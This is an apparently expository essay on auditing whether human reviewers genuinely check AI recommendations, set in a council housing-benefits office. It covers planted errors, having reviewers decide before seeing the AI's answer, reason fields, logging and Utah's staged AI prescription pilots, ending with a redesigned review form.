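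The catch rate also needs to be compared with how often officers override the AI in ordinary cases. An officer who rejected half of all recommendations at random would catch about half the planted errors without reading anything. If the officers who caught 45% override only 0.3% of other cases, random rejection cannot explain their result. A miss is harder to interpret, because the officer may not have looked at the file, or may have read it and still trusted the AI, as some physicians probably did when they edited faulty draft messages without fixing the error.

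Airports routinely use planted errors. Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that security officers get little practice at finding them. Many countries require threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag and records whether the officer spots it. At many airports under EU rules, officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

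The planted images also help keep officers alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). An office that plants errors may therefore catch more real ones, so its measured catch rate could be higher than the rate before the planting started.

Reviewers may learn to spot the planted cases. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 officers at a European airport rate 600 planted images, and 34% of the images showed visible flaws or unrealistic scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. On average, officers at the airport caught 88% of planted images. If they spotted every flawed or unrealistic image, they caught only about 82% of the others. Officers may also start looking for flaws instead of weapons. The problem was mostly confined to images in which the software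 had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray. Of those, 65% had a flaw or an unrealistic scene, compared with 8% of the images of bags, so choosing the images more carefully would remove much of the problem.

Officers in the housing office might recognise a planted claim because the claimant has no earlier correspondence, or because the AI has again missed exactly 900 euros of holiday pay. The council would have to vary the errors. It can also plant only the kinds of error it has thought of, and officers who are good at finding missed holiday pay may still overlook a dependent child.

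A planted error can do harm if someone acts on it. A weapon that exists only on a screen cannot get onto an aircraft, but a planted refusal could reach a real claimant. The council can prevent this by using invented claimants and having the software stop the letter. A planted overdose in a live medical chart is harder to make safe, because a nurse might give the dose before anyone removes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends including known-wrong cases in reviewers' training, where they cannot hurt anyone. But people in training know they are being tested, so they may perform better than they do in their everyday work.

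Software faults sometimes test reviewers without anyone planting wrong answers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether a report about a child needs investigation, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. For a time the software miscalculated some scores, partly because database queries wrongly returned zeros. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to ignore it. They could compare the score with the caller's account and the family's records. Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so this was a mild test, but the finding is good evidence that the workers were not just copying the software.

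### Watching reviewers work

An observer can see things that a log doesn't record, such as whether the officer is looking at the payslip or at a phone. Berdahl and colleagues used observers and found that emergency residents had charted examinations that nobody saw them do. An observer who stays for a few days may also hear a manager discourage overrides, which is some of the best available evidence on whether reviewers have real power.

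Observation is slow and expensive, as Rule and colleagues point out, and people may behave differently when someone is watching. Careless work under observation is therefore strong evidence that an officer is usually careless, but careful work is weaker evidence of usual care. Observers can't see an officer's judgment, but they could ask, with the file closed, what the payslip showed and what would have changed the decision. An officer who has just read the file should be able to answer, although a good answer does not prove that the officer would have dared to disagree with the AI.

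### Targets and surveillance

Any of these measures can become a target. If the council demands three minutes per case, officers can leave files open for three minutes. If it demands a 5% override rate, they can reject correct recommendations, which will harm claimants. Ahn (2026), in *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, recommends checking correction rates, reasons and review times instead of trusting an organisation's word that oversight exists, but warns that a high correction rate is not good oversight in itself.

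The council can make cheating harder by combining tests that require different tricks. Leaving a file open increases the recorded review time but doesn't help an officer catch planted errors. Rejecting recommendations at random catches more of them, but a second reviewer will find the wrong rejections. Realistic planted errors are the hardest test to cheat, because the easiest way to do well is to look for errors. The council should also check its existing targets. If it judges officers by completed cases per hour, an override that takes ten minutes counts against them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says that overriding should not harm an officer's career under such a measure.

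Organisations can also game the tests. Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU policy documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. A council whose reviewers catch only 45% of planted errors could publish their average review time instead of that figure. The council would be more credible if it announced its tests and thresholds in advance and let an outside body run the tests.

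The other main objection is that recording how long employees look at each document is surveillance, and that managers may use the data for other purposes. The Stanford recordings are a mild example of such reuse. The hospital kept them for 14 days, mainly for technical support, and Sinha and colleagues used them for research after an ethics board waived the need for consent. A manager could also use the same recordings to discipline employees.

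Organisations can make these checks less intrusive. The researchers who tried image recognition selected clinicians and sessions at random and hid other applications on the screen. Seeded errors and re-review don't require screen recording. A council can also publish results for the whole office without naming anyone. This may protect officers too. If all of them miss most seeded errors at 90 cases a day, the caseload is a more likely cause than laziness.

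However, results for the whole office will not identify an officer who reads nothing. A reasonable compromise is to look at an individual's log only after a strong warning sign, such as hundreds of decisions made without opening a payslip. Claimants also have an interest in these checks, since the council has told them that a person reviewed their case.

The table compares what each test can establish about the reviewer's presence, access to the evidence, judgment and power to change the outcome.

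| Test | Presence | Access | Judgment | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review time | Good evidence that someone was logged in | Can rule out reading, but not prove it | Can rule it out when the time is far too short | None |
| Files opened | Good evidence that someone was logged in | Strong if a file stayed closed, weaker if it was open | Can rule it out if nobody opened the evidence | None |
| Override rate | Shows that someone acted in the overridden cases | Weak | Weak without an independent error rate | Overrides show that some changes are possible; a low rate is ambiguous |
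| Text similarity | None | Only suggests which files to check | Only suggests which files to check | None |
| Re-review of a sample | None | Weak | Indirect, because it tests the decision and not the reviewer | None |
| Seeded errors | Good when someone catches the error | Good if the error is visible only in the evidence | Strong for the office as a whole, for the kinds of error planted | Some, if officers can correct the error in the normal way |
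| Direct observation | Strong | Strong | Moderate, and better with questions afterwards | Good if the observer also sees how managers react |

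## Record designs that encourage real review

If officers catch fewer than half of the errors the council plants, it can give them more time or change what the form requires. On most review forms, officers decide first and then confirm that they thought about the case. A form can instead require some of that thinking, for instance by having officers record a decision before they see the AI's answer. Such forms usually take longer to complete, and officers can learn to fill in any of them without reviewing anything.

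### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) points out that public bodies typically show officials the software's assessment first and then let them confirm or change it. Its example is RisCanvi, which estimates how likely prisoners in Catalonia are to reoffend. The official has one button to validate the assessment and one to modify it, and never has to state their own view before validating. Officials disagree with the system 3.2% of the time.

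If the software hides its answer until the officer has entered a decision, the officer needs to look at the evidence first. The file then holds the officer's first and final decisions. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) describes an experiment that used this order. Participants made a prediction, saw an AI's advice and predicted again, and the researchers compared the two predictions to calculate how much each person relied on the AI. Nobody can calculate this from an ordinary review file, because it holds only the final decision.

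DOCUEVAL, a tool for assessing documents such as grant proposals, already works this way. Reviewers must finish their own evaluation before they can see the AI's (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025). The tool then shows the two side by side, highlights the differences, and supports each of the AI's points with excerpts from the document and links to the relevant policy clauses. Its developers demonstrated it on a single research paper and did not test whether reviewers caught more errors. The excerpts also won't show anything the AI has overlooked, such as the holiday pay, so the officer has to find it during their own evaluation.

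Experiments on whether reviewers should judge a case before seeing the AI's advice have had mixed results. In the first of Agudo and colleagues' two experiments, 150 people in Spain read witness statements and judged how likely it was that three defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI system gave assessments that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Across both experiments, wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it before judging. That difference is partly built into the design, because the people who judged first had not yet seen the advice. But the others made their judgment after the AI's assessment had left the screen, and it still affected them, so an officer who has read a recommendation probably can't return to an independent view by closing it.

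In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people two puzzles that tempt most people into a wrong answer. One group worked without ChatGPT, another could click on prepared ChatGPT prompts from the start, and a third could answer first and then consult ChatGPT.

| Group | People | Average score | ChatGPT prompts per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 33% | None |
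| ChatGPT from the start | 41 | 49% | 0.63 |
| Own answer first, then ChatGPT | 39 | 67% (38% before ChatGPT) | 1.33 |

ChatGPT's answers were always correct, so people who consulted it more would probably score higher. The study suggests that answering first made people more willing to ask for help. It can't show whether they became better at recognising wrong answers, which a reviewer has to do.

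*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found almost the opposite with experts. In the study, 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who entered provisional answers before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely changed their answers and were less likely than the others to want a colleague's opinion. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but those who saw its answers from the start gained only marginally because they also followed its mistakes. Entering provisional answers did not make the task take longer.

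Deciding first therefore seems to protect the officer's own judgment, including when it is wrong. This is good for the record, since the first answer is real evidence of what the officer thought. It is less clearly good for the claimant, because the officer may then be a poor choice to settle the disagreement.

Berger (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tests a design in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. Their answer stands if they agree, and a second person breaks the tie if they don't. In all ten datasets, which included medical diagnosis and spotting misinformation, this was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. Berger argues that this is because people cannot tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice well enough.

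Agreement between the officer and the AI is stronger evidence that an answer is right when they judge the claim separately. Suppose the AI is right on 95% of housing claims, the officer working alone is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree on 86% of claims, and 99.4% of those shared answers will be right. If the officer always adopts the AI's answer, they will agree every time and be right 95% of the time. Assuming unrelated mistakes is optimistic, since a badly labelled payslip could mislead both.

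The main drawback is that officers have to do the whole job, so a council that bought the AI to reduce their reading saves nothing on the cases they decide first. It also needs a second officer for the 14% of cases on which the first officer and the AI disagree.

The design stops working if officers can guess the hidden recommendation. If the council sends them only claims that the AI recommends refusing, an officer can enter "refuse" before opening the file, so the queue has to include claims that the AI recommends paying. Default answers are another risk. In Fogliato and colleagues' interface, every finding was set to "no" by default, and only about 7% of the findings were present. A radiologist who clicked straight through would have recorded a full set of provisional answers, about 93% of them correct. There is no sign that any radiologist did this, but a council should leave the field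 blank.

### Reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing

A form can make it easier for officers to agree with the AI than to disagree, even if nobody at the council intended that. Suppose the form closes the case with one click if the officer agrees, but asks for a two-minute explanation if the officer disagrees. An officer who disagrees ten times in a day spends 20 minutes on explanations, enough time to handle five more cases. A colleague who has the same doubts but clicks "agree" ten times finishes earlier and has nothing to explain to a manager who dislikes overrides.

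Requiring officers to write a sentence whether they agree or disagree with the AI, in line with the ICO's audit advice, means that agreeing takes as much writing as disagreeing. At 30 seconds a sentence, an officer with 90 cases a day spends 45 minutes writing, mostly on cases where the officer is right to agree.

Hospitals have long experience of requiring doctors to give a reason only when they disagree with software. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another, the software often shows an alert. The doctor can cancel the order or dismiss the alert, and many systems require a reason for dismissing it. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight et al., 2013) studied such alerts in American primary care and found that clinicians dismissed about 60% of them. The required reason did not stop clinicians from disagreeing with the software, probably because many alerts were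 of little use and a reason took only a moment to enter.

The reasons clinicians entered were poor evidence of what they did next. Slight and colleagues examined 121 dismissals that the researchers considered appropriate and in which the clinician had entered that they would monitor the patient as recommended. According to the charts, the clinician did so in only 43 cases (35.5%). Some monitoring may have gone unrecorded, but a gap that large suggests many clinicians chose the entry because it let them carry on. "Will monitor" is also an odd reason because it is a promise about later work, which nobody can check when the clinician enters it.

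Menus make this worse. Wright and colleagues (2019), in *Structured Override Reasons for Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Electronic Health Records*, compared ten American sites and found that three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of overrides: the clinician would monitor or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant, or the benefit outweighed the risk. Each can be true, but they fit almost any patient. If the council used a menu like this for agreements too, reviewers would probably choose "evidence supports recommendation" in most files.

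A reason in the officer's own words is harder to produce without reading the file, provided the council doesn't let its drafting tool fill in that field. Officers will still start to reuse favourite sentences, but the requirement does some good as long as the sentences differ where the evidence differs.

### Expecting to explain the decision

Officers might also review more carefully if they expect somebody to question them. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the psychological research and found that expecting to be questioned helps only under fairly narrow conditions. People think more self-critically if they learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to someone whose views they don't know. That person should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how they reached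 the decision. If people know that person's views, they tend to move towards them. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to defend their decision.

Ordinary review forms meet few of these conditions. The officer writes the reason after deciding, for a manager known to prefer closed cases and few overrides. If this account is right, the officer will learn to agree with the AI and give good-sounding reasons for doing so.

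What people are accountable for also matters. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had participants work with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. They studied two kinds of error: missing a problem because the aid had not flagged it, and following the aid's instruction although better information contradicted it. In the housing office, an officer would make the first error by overlooking the dependent child and the second by refusing the claim despite the payslip. Participants made fewer of these errors when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This finding gives a council no reason to expect fewer errors from holding its officers accountable for cases per hour.

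Newer experiments with AI advice have tested financial incentives more than explanations. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that paying participants for accuracy made them more likely to override the AI. Its finding about when people decline to answer may be more useful for designing a form. In one experiment, participants without a bonus declined to answer 35% of the time when they had no AI advice, but only 1% of the time when they had it. A bonus raised the 1% to only 7%. A form with only "agree" and "disagree" buttons gives reviewers no way to record that they can't tell, so the council should add "cannot tell from the file" and offer it before the AI's answer appears.

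Having to explain a decision is different from earning a bonus for it, and the council would need to adapt the older experiments to an office. It could tell officers that any case may come up, draw two per officer at random each week, and have a colleague from another team spend ten minutes asking about each how the officer reached the decision. That takes 20 minutes of an officer's week, plus the colleague's time to read the files. But an officer with 90 cases a day handles 450 a week, so the chance of having to explain any particular one is less than half of one per cent. Participants in a laboratory, by contrast, know that somebody will question them about their current task. Whether such a small chance has any effect in an office is an open question.

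The interviews can also become a ritual. Officers will compare notes on what the colleague asks and work out what the colleague wants to hear, and after a few months they may have a good answer ready for each question. Rotating the interviewers would slow this down but make scheduling harder.

### Whether writing a reason improves the decision

Reviewers who have to write a reason may notice gaps in it and change their minds. But they may instead decide first and then write a justification, in which case the council spends 45 minutes a day on writing that doesn't change its decisions.

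Hussein Keke and colleagues draw on a model of reasoning developed by Pennycook and colleagues, in which people give their first intuitive answer unless they notice that something conflicts with it. If they do notice, they think harder, and may either set the first answer aside and consider others or rationalise it. Both take time and can produce a good paragraph, so an auditor cannot tell which one took place from the length of the review or the quality of the writing.

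People can also explain decisions they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed participants pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face they found more attractive. On some trials, the experimenters secretly swapped the photographs, handed participants the one they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants missed most of the swaps and readily gave reasons for preferring the face they had turned down. Income rules leave less room for invented reasons than taste in faces does, because the facts limit what anyone can say. Still, the housing officer who clicked "agree" without much thought could easily write a sentence in support.

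The best evidence that writing down reasons can help concerns reasons against one's own answer. In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) asked people to answer two-option general-knowledge questions and state how sure they were. Some had to write a reason for their answer, some a reason against it, and some one of each. Writing a contrary reason brought people's confidence closer to how often they were right, while writing a supporting reason made no difference. The experiment measured confidence, not the quality of decisions about other people, but much of a reviewer's job is recognizing which decisions to doubt.

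Taken together, the studies give little support to the usual field, in which the officer explains a choice already made. The case is stronger for having the officer write a reason before seeing the AI's answer, or state the evidence against their own decision. For example, an officer who writes "Payroll data show income above the limit" next to "pay the claim" has to explain why the 900 euros doesn't count.

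The council can test whether writing reasons improves its own officers' judgment by planting known errors in the cases they review. It would randomly assign cases to a form with no reason field, a form that asks for the reason after the decision, or a form that asks for it before. If writing improves judgment, officers should catch more errors with the second form than with the first. If it only produces justification, the second form will produce better-written records but the same catch rate, and any improvement in that rate will come from the third.

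### What the officer writes and what the log records

Pre-filled text saves a few seconds, but it supplies the words the officer should have had to look for. An empty field at least leaves a visible gap when nobody looked. But as the Medicare macro rule showed, officers can easily meet a requirement for case-specific content with somebody else's detail, so the form has to require a fact that the AI's recommendation does not contain.

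*More Isn't Always Better* describes a version of such a check, in which participants had to select the features that the AI had highlighted in its explanation before they could go on. This makes sense in an experiment about advice, where the researchers need to know that people have read it, but in a housing office it would show only that the officer had read the recommendation.

In a better field, the officer enters which document was decisive for the claim and what it shows. Most entries will be routine, such as "March payslip: basic pay only", and easy to guess without opening the file, because most payslips do show only basic pay. The council could require a detail that nobody could guess, such as the tax deducted in March, but the officer would then be copying out a number just to prove that the file was open, which software can establish without anyone typing.

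This suggests dividing the record between the log and the officer. The log records which files the officer opened, when and for how long, and when the AI's answer appeared. The officer writes down what a log cannot contain: which fact mattered, why it mattered, and anything learned outside the system, such as what an employer said on the telephone. DOCUEVAL keeps audit logs of all oversight activity alongside the reviewers' comments. New York's proposed insurance law would instead have doctors state their own review times, which a log could supply more reliably.

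Typing a list of documents takes an officer 15 seconds each time, and dropping this step would save each officer more than 22 minutes a day. But the council would have to pay for the software and limit who may see the data.

Automatic logs typically fail by using wording that claims more than the software recorded. If the software recorded only that a document was on the screen for 42 seconds, but the entry reads "The officer reviewed the March payslip", the log contains an attestation that no officer made. The software will add the same attestation for everyone who opens the file and looks away. The entry should use the word "opened" and give the time.

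### Fewer cases, fuller review

Filling in all these fields takes time away from reviewing the claim, and a reviewer with 90 cases a day may not have enough time for both. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical weaknesses or focusing on borderline cases. Some preferred the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a good reason not to let reviewers pick their own sample.

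Utah is trying a schedule that starts with full review and then reduces it. In October 2026 it approved a pilot in which software from the company Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions, according to Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, an article for Becker's. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description of the three stages:

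| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | The software prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

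To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) requires the company to follow the safety protocol in its proposal and bars it from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. The company also reports to the state every month. The office's director told KSL that the reports cover "things like the number of patients that they've served" and any outcomes observed (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*).

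The schedule requires the most careful checking when the state knows least about the software, and 100 patients are few enough for physicians to take their time. It also bases a decision on the results of the review, which few review forms do. But the agreement target has a serious flaw, because careless review can make the software look better. Two physicians who approve every prescription unread will produce 100% agreement and move the software to a stage with less supervision, whereas careful physicians might object often enough to hold it back.

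The adverse-event condition offers some protection, but not much. Even if none of the first 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. Similarly, 95 agreements out of 100 are consistent with a long-run agreement rate anywhere from 89% to 98%.

Utah's earlier prescription-renewal pilots suggest that physicians do sometimes object. In Doctronic's pilot, physicians check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That rate would fall short of Nolla's 95%. The reviewers were Doctronic's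 own physicians, who had no obvious reason to make the product look worse. The state has since started an independent review. A third company, Legion Health, needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 psychiatric renewals, according to PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients*. To meet that target, its physicians can object to at most four.

Physicians could fix the flaw by writing down their own treatment choice before they see the software's. For acne this would be quick, since Nolla's software handles only treatments that patients apply to the skin. Agreement would then mean that the physician and the software had chosen the same treatment separately, and a physician who wasn't paying attention would lower the agreement rate instead of raising it.

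In the third stage, nobody checks nine out of ten ordinary prescriptions. If the software wrote 1,000 a month and ten were wrong, the sample would include one of them on average, and in about a third of months it would include none. Reduced review also tends to stay reduced. ABC News reports only conditions for moving forward, but a schedule also needs conditions for moving back, such as a fall in agreement or a new version of the software.

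### Rebuilding a benefits form

Suppose the council has ended up with the six-field form, which an officer can complete in 90 seconds without opening the claim. In the version on the right, the officer records a decision and the reasons for it before seeing the AI's recommendation. The times are estimates that the council would have to check.

| Old field | Seconds | Replacement | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
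| Attestation: "I have reviewed this case and agree with the recommendation" | 15 | The officer's own decision: pay, refuse, or cannot tell from the file | 5 |
| Typed list of documents consulted | 15 | None, because the log records which files the officer opened | 0 |
| Confidence in the recommendation, from 1 to 5 | 15 | None, because "cannot tell" covers the cases that need action | 0 |
| Reason code from a menu | 15 | One sentence: which fact decides the claim, and which document shows it | 30 |
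| Tick: "I have considered the claimant's circumstances" | 15 | A few words: what in the file points the other way | 15 |
| Tick: "I am aware of the risk of automation bias" | 15 | None, because a second officer decides if the first one and the AI disagree | 0 |
| Total | 90 | Total | 50 |

For the claim with the holiday pay, the officer would enter "pay", then "March payslip: 900 euros is holiday pay, excluded under the income rules", then "payroll total is over the limit". The software would then show that the AI recommends refusal and pass the file to a second officer, who would open the payslip and pay the claim. The first officer would not have to write an extra explanation for disagreeing with the AI. As long as the queue also contains claims that the AI would pay, the officer also could not have avoided the disagreement by guessing the AI's recommendation.

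The new form saves 40 seconds a case, or an hour a day over 90 cases. If the first officer and the AI disagree on 14% of claims, the second officer has about 13 to decide, which takes about 50 minutes at four minutes each. Two phone calls to claimants whose files were unclear would use up the remaining ten minutes. So the redesign takes about as much time as it saves, and leaves no extra time for reading payslips.

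The field for contrary evidence will probably be the first to become a formality. Many claims have no contrary evidence, so "nothing" will often be the correct entry, and after a few weeks officers may enter it automatically. The council can check for this by comparing the entries in planted cases that officers got right with those in planted cases that they got wrong. If "nothing" is equally common in both, an auditor can't use the field to tell whether the officer looked, and the council should delete it so that officers can spend those 15 seconds reviewing the claim.
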